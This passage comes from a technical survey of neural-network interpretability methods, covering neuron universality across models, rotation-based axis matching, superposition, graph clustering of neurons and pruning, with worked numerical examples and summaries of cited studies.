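where the entries of P are not negative, each row sums to 1/Nₓ and each column to 1/Nᵧ, and Nₓ and Nᵧ are the numbers of units. For networks of equal size, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. In the example, the wide network scores only 0.5 against each of the others. Rotation doesn't change a layer's width, so the gap between own and random axes is less exposed to this problem than the scores themselves.

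Khosla and Williams applied soft matching to pairs of image classifiers. Similarity fell steadily as they rotated one network in the pair, whether the two differed in random seed, architecture or training dataset.

### MLP neurons that recur across models

Language models show the same effect in their MLPs, but only for a small share of neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after an approximate random rotation of each layer, and averaged the result over the other models. They called a neuron universal if this average excess was above 0.5.

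In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled, and the share depends heavily on the choice. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same method to GPT-2 small during training, finds that 5.7% of neurons pass at a threshold of 0.5 and 11.3% at 0.4.

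Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally respond strongly, as a neuron dedicated to one rare feature would. The other neurons' pre-activations are close to Gaussian across tokens. Nandan and colleagues found that the share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% to 5.7% between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, and that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoint.

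They also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 works almost as well without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The result needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which neurons to delete.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested the residual stream, where the architecture gives no reason to expect special axes. Their 12 models come from six families, have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and include three Mamba models, which are not transformers. They averaged activations over the tokens of each sentence or word. For sentences, they left out the first token, and also the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the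 rest and inflated the results.

The comparison between models paired Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. Scores were computed on 627 sentences and averaged over four depths. The average score was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models matched best, at 0.30, but their gap was about as large as the others.

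The second kind of target was brain activity, measured in voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) in regions that respond to language. Nine people had read the same sentences in a scanner, over two experiments. The third kind was linguistic features, including whether a sentence is grammatical and how strongly people associate a word with each sense. For these targets, the scores are averages over all layers after the embedding.

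| Target | Average gap between own and random axes | Models with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
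| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The gap does not depend on a particular layer. The average gap was positive in all 32 combinations of four depths and the eight targets, counting other models as one target, and was statistically significant in 28.

De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear readout for each linguistic feature. In every model, the readout's weights were concentrated on fewer axes than after a random rotation. This suggests that a few of the stream's own axes carry more of a feature than the same number of random axes.

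To find out when the gap appears, De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models in each pair differed only in random seed and data order. The average gap was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came after step 30,000 of 143,000. Training therefore accounts for most of the gap, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause. They mention the Adam optimizer, and suggest that a stream axis may inherit the behavior of a few MLP neurons that write to it strongly.

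### How much a small gap can show

The consistency of the result is good evidence that the stream's axes are not completely arbitrary. But the p-value of 0.0005 for the comparison between models doesn't measure the size of the effect. It is the smallest value the test can give with 12 pairs, and it occurs whenever all 12 differences have the same sign. The pairs are also not independent, because they all include the same Pythia-160M model. The brain and feature results don't have this weakness, and they agree with the result between models.

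The effect is too small to justify treating a single stream axis as a meaningful unit. At a correlation of 0.27, an axis accounts for about 7% of the variance of its match, compared with about 6% at 0.25.

The brain results are fragile in other ways. The correlations are all below 0.1, partly because the scans are noisy. The gap in the second experiment becomes marginal if negative correlations don't count as matches. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all axes share a component with the same sign.

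Optimized rotations scored higher than the models' own axes for every target and every model. This is partly because the search starts from the model's own axes and keeps the best result on the validation set, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the ranking. For all language-responsive voxels, the scores in the second experiment were 0.036 for random axes, 0.047 for the model's own axes and 0.067 for optimized ones, which puts the model's own axes about a third of the way from random to optimized. The proportion was the same in the first experiment.

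The optimized scores for linguistic features are much higher, from 0.59 for category membership to 0.78 for grammatical sentences. They show that each feature has a direction that represents it well, but they do not identify a better complete set of axes for the stream. A grammatical label is a single target, so the search only has to turn one axis towards the best direction for that label. The 16 feature tasks have 23 target columns in total, and even the narrowest models in the study have 768 axes, so it is not surprising that a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as separate ones.

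Comparing models is more demanding, because one rotation has to work for hundreds of targets at once. Optimized axes also did much better here. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of image networks and of the brain's perceptual areas are much closer to the optimum than those of language models.

### The same features in different arrangements

A low matching score does not show that two models represent different features. Suppose two models each store four independent features with equal variance, A, B, C and D, in two dimensions. Both arrange them in opposite pairs, as some of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did:

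- The first model's axes carry A − B and C − D.
- The second model's axes carry A − C and B − D.

Every axis of the first model has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis of the second, so the matching score is 0.5. The best rotation raises it only to 0.71, but both models represent the same four features. If the features are sparse, a decoder could recover them from either model and match them perfectly.

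In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) analyze this effect in general by treating each neuron as a weighted mixture of shared features. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two neurons depends only on how similar their weights are. A one-to-one match is then perfect only if both networks mix the features in the same way, apart from the order and sign of the neurons. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

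Longon and colleagues tested whether training produces such differences. They trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons on 64 sparse features, using a different seed for each network in a pair. Almost every neuron's mixture of the shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with that of its closest counterpart in the other network. They then trained a sparse dictionary on each network and compared the dictionaries' latents (the learned features) instead of the neurons. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for those with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks had kept different features.

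The results for real image classifiers were less uniform. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of two kinds of network, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and compared an intermediate and a deep layer of each:

| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Score fell | Score rose |
| Vision transformer | Score rose | Score rose more |

Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have sparser features and therefore more superposition, while in the intermediate layer of ResNet50, errors in the dictionary outweigh any benefit. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody knows the true features of these networks. They also acknowledge that the dictionaries might raise the score by constructing new representations rather than recovering existing ones.

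Linear regression, which predicts each target from all the source columns together, is less sensitive to the arrangement because it can recombine features. Using one network's latents to predict the other's neurons still generally improved the scores. Predicting latents from latents usually gave lower scores than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because the errors of the two dictionaries add up. Latents also predicted brain responses to images better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in the participant reported in detail.

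Longon and colleagues did not test language models, but if the same effect occurs in them, the score of 0.27 underestimates how many features the 12 models share. One finding from the Pythia training runs would fit this explanation. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the matching score peaked early and then dropped, while a similarity measure that ignores rotation kept rising. Models can apparently become more alike overall while their individual axes match less well.

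The gap between the scores on the models' own axes and on random axes is still informative, because both scores compare the same two models. It measures how closely the models' axes match, not how many features the models share.

### Neurons that respond to a word form

Matching axes can also share something simpler than a concept, such as a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" looks polysemantic, but may only be responding to the word "bank". In that case it represents one feature and is not evidence of superposition.

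They separated the two explanations by using 407 words with several meanings in example sentences. They compared pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither, and measured overlap as the similarity of the MLP activations at the tested word in each sentence. In all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

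Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the effect as a ratio:

(overlap from word alone − overlap from meaning alone) / (overlap from both − overlap from neither)

A positive value means that word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio was 0.71 in the token embeddings, 0.74 in the first MLP and 0.29 in the last. Ait Hou and Hwa take the slight initial rise as evidence that the effect is not just carried over from the embeddings. But the ratio is below 0.71 by the second layer, so most of the effect may be word identity that fades as later layers compute meaning.

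Standard measures of polysemanticity count this overlap as superposition. For neurons that these measures flag, about 57% of the activating input pairs shared a word form. That figure applies only to inputs containing words with several meanings, and does not mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for GPT-2 and reclassified an average of 10.4% of the flagged neurons. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 neurons that responded most reliably to each word. Dictionaries do not remove the problem, since in two small models 18% to 36% of the latents active on these words failed to distinguish their meanings. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large did no better.

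The same confound could affect the rotation test. Two models given the same sentences also receive the same words, so their axes can match because both respond to a word or an ending. The grammatical targets have a similar problem. An axis that responds to "forgotten" but not "forgot" could match a label for correct participles without representing grammar. De Varda and colleagues found that the gap tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural contrasts. Responses to word forms would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test for such responses. One control is to repeat the match on inputs that keep the word but change its meaning, and on inputs that change the word but keep the meaning.

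## Grouping neurons into clusters

Researchers cluster neurons in the hope that a network contains groups that do separate jobs. An analyst could then study a few groups instead of thousands of neurons. Most of the early work used image classifiers and turned each network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted edges.

### From a network to a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*:

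1. Treat every input, neuron and output as a node.
2. Join nodes in adjacent layers by edges. The weight of an edge is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two nodes.
3. Divide the nodes into k clusters so that as much edge weight as possible stays inside clusters.
4. Score the division.

In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, each node is a channel, meaning all the outputs of one filter.

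In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) also tried basing edges on the squared rank correlation between neurons' activations across many inputs. These edges can link neurons in any two layers. Both kinds of edge ignore signs, so two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions count as closely tied.

The usual score is the normalized cut:

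n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees in the cluster. The score is 0 when no edge crosses a cluster boundary. The score divided by k is the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary. Hod and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, so their scores are half as large.

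Finding the division with the lowest score is intractable for large graphs, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. If the matrix A holds the edge weights and the diagonal matrix D holds the degrees, the method solves (D − A)u = λDu and keeps the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per node, so every node gets k coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups nodes whose coordinates are close. For example, if a graph consists of two unconnected parts, two eigenvalues are 0 and all nodes in the same part get the same coordinates.

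The method still depends on the neuron axes, even though it uses eigenvectors. These eigenvectors only indicate which neurons belong together and, unlike principal components, are not directions in activation space. Rotating a layer changes the graph and therefore the clusters.

### One function, two graphs

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Input 1 connects only to hidden unit 1, which connects only to output 1, and input 2 connects to output 2 through hidden unit 2 in the same way. All four weights are 1 and the hidden layer is linear, so the network copies its inputs. Putting each path in its own cluster cuts no edges, so the normalized cut is 0.

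If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, the network still copies its inputs, but every input now connects to both hidden units, and both hidden units connect to every output. All eight edges have weight 0.707. Keeping the original clusters cuts four edges, with a total weight of 2.83, and each cluster has a volume of 5.66. The normalized cut is 2.83/5.66 + 2.83/5.66 = 1, and no other division into two clusters scores lower. Smaller rotations also affect the score; after a 10-degree rotation, the original clusters score 0.30.

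The graph has therefore changed from perfectly separable to thoroughly mixed, even though the function is the same. In a linear layer or a transformer's residual stream, a poor clustering score may reflect only the choice of axes.

A ReLU on the hidden layer rules out this rotation but still allows the reordering and positive rescaling that Godfrey and colleagues identified. Of these two, only rescaling affects the clusters. In the example with eight weights of size 0.707, putting a ReLU on the two hidden units makes them neurons and leaves the best cut at 1. If we then multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and do the reverse for the second neuron, the function doesn't change, but the best cut falls to 0.02. One cluster now contains both inputs and the first neuron, and the other contains both outputs and the second neuron. Both neurons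 still use both inputs and affect both outputs, so the apparent separation is an artifact of the rescaling.

Filan and colleagues recognized this problem and fixed each neuron's scale when they trained networks to be clusterable, but they did not apply the correction when measuring ordinary networks. The weight graphs of Hod and colleagues have the same problem. Their rank correlations avoid it, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number does not change their order. An analyst who clusters a ReLU network by its weights should first rescale each neuron's incoming weight vector to the same length and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate.

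### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues asked whether trained networks are more clusterable than expected by chance. They compared each network with untrained networks and with 50 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. The second comparison matters because a few very large weights can produce a low score wherever they are in the layer.

The simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Some training runs used dropout or an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, and some ended with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. With 12 clusters, untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

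| Training | Normalized cut | Average for shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Most of these networks are more clusterable than chance, but their clusters are far from separate. Averaged over the 12 clusters, about 84% of a cluster's edge weight connects to neurons outside it after plain training, and about 70% does in the most clusterable case.

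The result also depends on the network and the settings. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, scored lower than all or nearly all of their shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks mostly did not, and a mid-sized one trained without regularization scored 8.19, while its copies averaged 3.82. When Filan and colleagues asked for two clusters instead of 12, none of the MNIST networks beat chance. Very low scores can be misleading, because some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights scored near 0 only because a few neurons were detached from the rest. The researchers retrained those networks.

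Further experiments link clusterability to learning. Before pruning, networks trained on random images with random labels, too many to memorize, were no more clusterable than untrained ones. When the random dataset was small enough to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized it, and after pruning they were all more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of digits side by side. The gap between trained and shuffled networks was larger when the network had to add two different digits than when both halves showed the same digit. Addition favors processing the halves separately at first.

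### Importance, coherence and two kinds of similarity

A low cut doesn't show that a cluster has a particular function, so Hod and colleagues tested clusters for importance and coherence. A cluster is important if ablating it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features. The researchers split each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

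The clusterings contained more highly important groups than chance would predict, but the average group was more important than random ones in only 7 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method. To test coherence, the researchers generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible. Clusters usually responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. The clusters did not specialize in particular classes of image, since ablating a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes, on average, than ablating a random group. Clusters based on weights and on correlations did about equally well.

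Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a related Berkeley thesis, adds that not all the groups are important and coherent, a conclusion that fits the averages better. Clustering is useful for finding groups to examine more closely, but membership in a cluster is weak evidence about what a neuron does.

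Clusters also depend on the definition of similarity. Two neurons may both respond to French text, for example, while one raises the probability of French words and the other that of accented letters. Grouping by inputs puts them together, but grouping by effects may not. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the two approaches in *Clustering units in neural networks*, using 249 small MNIST classifiers and four measures of similarity:

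| | Measure of similarity between two neurons |
|---|---|
| By inputs | How strongly their activations vary together |
| By inputs | Whether the same changes to the pixels affect both |
| By effects | Whether changing either one shifts the outputs in the same way |
| By effects | How much the loss's sensitivity to one depends on the other (a second derivative) |

The measures within each pair mostly produced similar groupings, but groupings by inputs had little in common with groupings by effects. This difference already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. An analyst therefore has to choose between inputs and effects before clustering, and a grouping by inputs does not justify claims about what the groups cause. Each measure also has a normalized version, which removes the effect of rescaling neurons.

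Lange and colleagues measured modularity instead of the normalized cut, and found that dropout increased it the most. Dropout made neurons near-copies of one another, so that the network could lose one and still have the information. Such clusters are real but not very interesting, and they suggest that the same effect may explain why dropout lowered the normalized cut in earlier work. Redundancy probably doesn't explain all of the clustering. When Hod and colleagues retrained one of their networks without dropout or weight penalties, the average group was still slightly more important than random groups under three of four clustering methods.

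### Training for clusterability

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of training networks to separate better into clusters. The first added a penalty on the graph's small eigenvalues, which are lower when the graph is easier to divide. In small digit classifiers, this lowered the normalized cut from 10.02 to 8.93 with no loss of accuracy. With pruning, the cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%. The second method assigned neurons to ten groups before training and weakened the initial weights between groups. After pruning, the larger MNIST networks had a normalized cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

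Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) went further in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They measured clusterability as the share of a layer's squared weights that connect nodes in the same cluster:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With k clusters of equal size, the score expected by chance is 1/k. Ordinary networks scored close to this. With two clusters, an image classifier scored about 0.6 and the language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60, against 0.5 by chance. With four clusters, Pythia-70m scored 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

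Golechha and colleagues then added C to the training objective, usually with four clusters. They divided the neurons into equal blocks and trained the network to fit them, rather than searching for natural groups. Fine-tuning Pythia-70m for two passes through the data raised its score with four clusters to 0.97.

The clusters were no more specialized than those of ordinary networks. In an image classifier, some clusters could recognize a class on their own, such as trucks, and accuracy on that class collapsed without them, but arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network showed similar specialization. When the language model Gemma was fine-tuned on chemistry questions, neither the clusterable version nor the ordinary one had specialized clusters, and the clusterable version performed worse.

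Training for clusterability also produced smaller circuits, which can save an analyst work even when the clusters have no meaning of their own. For each class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that made no difference to the result, until only a circuit remained. These circuits had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary image classifier than in the clusterable one. The researchers count only 0.37% of the network's parameters as connections that the training discouraged, so removing those connections can't explain the difference by itself. They also found smaller circuits in a digit classifier, but did not test this in language models.

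Golechha and colleagues also argue that separate clusters leave less room for superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so four separate blocks hold far fewer in total than one block of the combined size. This limits how many features a layer could store, but they did not measure how many the trained networks contained.

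There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the measure to language models. First, it uses raw weights, so rescaling neurons can change it. Second, the matrices that lead into and out of an MLP have the residual stream on one side, so clustering them means clustering the stream's axes as well as the neurons. Rotating the stream as described in the first section would change C without changing the model's output.

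### Neurons with several roles

Clustering can fail even when a network has separable functions, because those functions may not align with individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) demonstrated this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 11 tasks from neuroscience and focused on two that require unrelated computations. They looked for two parts of the network such that removing either one damages only one of the tasks. They measured this separation with an index, where 0 means no separation.

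| Parts removed | Networks with softplus, a smooth ReLU | Networks with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Sets of directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Sets of directions found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a more thorough search over groups of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The neurons form a privileged basis, yet the two computations are spread across them much as in the 45-degree example. Saha and colleagues had to name the two tasks in advance and train on them to find the right rotation, so their method can only check for known functions, not discover new ones. For pretrained vision and language models, they tested the directions by retrieving similar inputs, which gives weaker evidence about function than ablation would.

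Under superposition, grouping neurons can split features across groups, and a rotation can't fix this. Suppose a layer has four neurons and six features, and each feature uses a different pair of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent three features. A hard partition puts each neuron in only one group, so any division into two groups splits at least three of the features. If the features are independent and equally common, all pairs of neurons are equally correlated. Every two-way division of the correlation graph then has the same normalized cut, 1.33, but spectral clustering still returns one of them.

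When some features are more common than others, the clusters look more convincing but can be misleading. Correlations over a dataset mostly reflect common features. If a neuron responds to French text on 1% of inputs and to drug names on 0.01%, clustering will probably group it with other neurons that respond to French. The label "French" is right for most of the neuron's activations, but it doesn't show how deleting the group would affect the model's handling of drug names. Soft clusters, which let a neuron belong partly to several groups, would describe such a neuron better. Another option is to group the latents of a learned dictionary, which a later section covers.

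### Clusters as descriptions of wiring

Despite these objections, a low normalized cut does show that a group's neurons are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest, whatever they represent, provided the analyst has fixed the neurons' scale. This can guide a search for circuits, and sometimes it also reveals function. Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two digits shown side by side. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups were less selective.

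However, the inference from wiring to function must be tested separately. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) examined networks with hand-built modules, where the researchers could control how separate the wiring was. More separate wiring led to more separate functions, but only extremely separate wiring guaranteed separate functions. Networks with moderately separate wiring could have almost no separation of function.

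*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) makes the strongest recent case for groups of neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, rather than comparing weights or correlations. They ran ten million prompts and scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this product, because the gradient shrinks as the activation grows. They then linked neurons that appeared together among the top five in their layers more often than chance would predict, and clustered the resulting graph at six levels of detail. A neuron can belong to different groups at different levels, which relaxes the hard partition somewhat.

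One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating the six neurons changed the next-word probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Ablating every other MLP neuron in those layers, except four that matter on many kinds of prompt, gave only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a study of single neurons could easily have missed the group.

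Other groups handle plurals, closing brackets, copying names and addition. On new prompts, Shilov and colleagues counted a group as an explanation if removing it substantially changed the prediction and keeping only that group in its layers roughly preserved it. A group met this standard in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. These figures are somewhat generous because the test tries every consecutive stretch of a group's layers on each prompt, and only one has to pass. The test also leaves attention and all other layers intact. Predictions on the remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or on groups the search missed.

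## Removing neurons

Unlike clustering, pruning (deleting neurons) intervenes on the network, so it can provide causal evidence that weights and correlations cannot.

### How pruning works

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose a data distribution, such as Python code, on which the network has to keep working.
2. Score each neuron by how much it matters on that data.
3. Delete neurons from the lowest score up, by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero or cutting them out of the weight matrices.
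4. Optionally, retrain the smaller network to recover lost performance.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use two scores. Let L be the average loss on the chosen data, θ the network's parameters and g the set of parameters that belong to one neuron. If θ* is a copy of θ with the parameters in g set to zero, the ablation score is

s = |L(θ*) − L(θ)|

This requires a separate run of the network for every neuron, and even a small language model has more than 100,000. The attribution score is a cheaper estimate that uses the gradient, which can be computed once and reused for every neuron:

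ŝ = |Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) θᵢ|, summed over the parameters i in g

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate until the neuron's weights reach zero. Because both formulas take an absolute value, a neuron whose removal would lower the loss also gets a high score and stays in the network. Rescaling a ReLU neuron affects neither score.

### Two claims about a pruned network

If a pruned network performs well, the remaining neurons are enough for the task, but they may not be the ones that performed it in the original network. Retraining may have given them new roles, and a different selection might have worked equally well. *DRPruning* (2024), a method for compressing language models, reports that different runs pruned different neurons without a significant difference in perplexity. A basic control is therefore to delete the same number of neurons at random from another copy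 of the original network and retrain both pruned networks in the same way.

Whether a pruned network still works also depends on the test. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At 30% pruning, the model's instruction-following score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, but even at 50% it kept more than half its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tasks. Salim and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent loss of skill is a failure to answer in the expected form. A low math score after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the deleted neurons did math.

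Ranking damaged models by perplexity can also be misleading. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient.

| Model | Correct name preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact GPT-2 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of MLP neurons deleted by weight size | 17.7% | 74.6 |
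| 30% of attention heads deleted at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |

The model without the MLP neurons systematically chose the wrong name, although it still had all 26 attention heads known to handle the task. Yet it had better perplexity than the other pruned model. Both models were recognizably damaged, so the result is a reason for caution when comparing damaged models, not an example of hidden damage. The cause is also uncertain, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation assumes that they deleted the neurons with the largest weights, but their stated method deletes those with the smallest.

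### Deleting an axis of the triangle

The triangle from the first section illustrates the effect of deletion under superposition. Its features are A at (0, 1), B at (0.866, −0.5) and C at (−0.866, −0.5). Its layer has axes rather than neurons, but the procedure is the same.

Without the horizontal axis, B and C both become (0, −0.5), so no readout can distinguish them. Without the vertical axis, A vanishes, while B and C shrink to length 0.866 and point in opposite directions. If one feature is active at strength 1, the network's output is as follows:

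| Active feature | Output without the horizontal axis | Output without the vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| A | A at 1 | Nothing |
| B | B and C at 0.25 each | B at 0.75 |
| C | B and C at 0.25 each | C at 0.75 |

After the second deletion, retraining the readout could restore B and C to full strength but not A, because an input with only A active now gives the same activation vector as an input with no active features.

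If the three inputs are equally common and the loss is squared error, the ablation scores are 0.42 for the horizontal axis and 0.38 for the vertical one, so the procedure deletes the vertical axis and loses A. The attribution scores are both 0, because the intact network makes no errors on these inputs and the gradient is zero. The network needs both axes, so this linear estimate is wrong for each.

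If we rotate the layer by 120 degrees so that B points straight up, the function and the two scores stay the same. But deleting the vertical axis then removes B instead of A, so the feature that disappears depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Suppose the aim is to keep only A, which the rotation has moved to (−0.866, −0.5). Deleting the vertical axis leaves both A and C at 0.75, and deleting the horizontal axis makes them identical. Neither deletion keeps A and removes C, because the two features share both axes. A ReLU on the hidden layer would rule out the rotation, but polysemantic neurons would still cause the same difficulty.

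### Where the scores go wrong

In real models, the attribution score approximates the effect of ablation much more closely for neurons than for residual-stream axes. Michaud and colleagues compared the score with true ablation in Llama-3.2-1B on a batch of Python code, and found that the logarithms of the two measures had a correlation of 0.80 for MLP neurons and 0.05 for residual-stream axes. Deleting a stream axis affects every layer that reads from it or writes to it, which may be too large a change for a linear estimate.

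Gradients can also be a poor guide to how much to remove from each layer. *PALS* (2026), a paper on pruning individual weights, reports that dividing the deletions among layers by gradient-based importance gave worse results than dividing them at random.

True ablation has a different weakness, in that it can underrate redundant neurons. If two neurons do the same job, deleting either one may have no effect, so both get a low score and the procedure deletes both. The group of six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found is an example. Scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds. When Salim and colleagues rescored the surviving units, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. Pruning in small steps and recalculating the scores each time reduces both problems.

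### Entangled skills in the parity task

Michaud and colleagues tested whether pruning can separate skills in small networks with known subtasks. Each input is a string of 24 bits. The first six are control bits, which switch subtasks 0 to 5 on or off. The other 18 are divided among the subtasks, three to each. The network has to decide whether the bits belonging to the active subtasks contain an odd or even number of ones in total.

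The training data contained two families of problems. The first consisted of subtasks 0, 1 and 2, separately and all three together, and the second consisted of subtasks 3, 4 and 5 in the same arrangement. The goal was to keep the first combined task and remove the second.

Training a small network on only the wanted task would avoid the problem of separation, but it doesn't always work. In a harder version with a 16-bit combined task, 27 of 40 networks learned the task when the training data included its simpler parts, but none of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within the same training limit. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and that many real skills don't need such a curriculum. For skills that do, the practical route is to train a broad network and then narrow it.

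They scored the neurons of the trained networks by ablation on the first combined task, then deleted them in order, starting with the lowest score. Accuracy fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task restored it at higher levels of pruning. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived.

Michaud and colleagues pruned the networks as far as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on the wanted task. In many networks, a little training could then also recover some accuracy on the unwanted task. Some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks in both families, much as A and C share both axes in the rotated triangle.

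The degree of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed. In some networks, pruning permanently removed the ability to do the second task, even though all the networks had the same architecture and kind of training data. One trained network is therefore not enough to establish whether two skills can be separated in general.

### Concentrating a skill with group lasso

To make the networks easier to prune, Michaud and colleagues trained them further on the wanted task with a group lasso penalty:

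R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²), with the inner sum over the parameters i in g

The penalty is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. It is 2 for two neurons with weight vectors of length 1, but only 1.41 if one neuron is deleted and the other's weight vector has length 1.41. A penalty on squared weights would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favor one strong neuron over two weaker ones.

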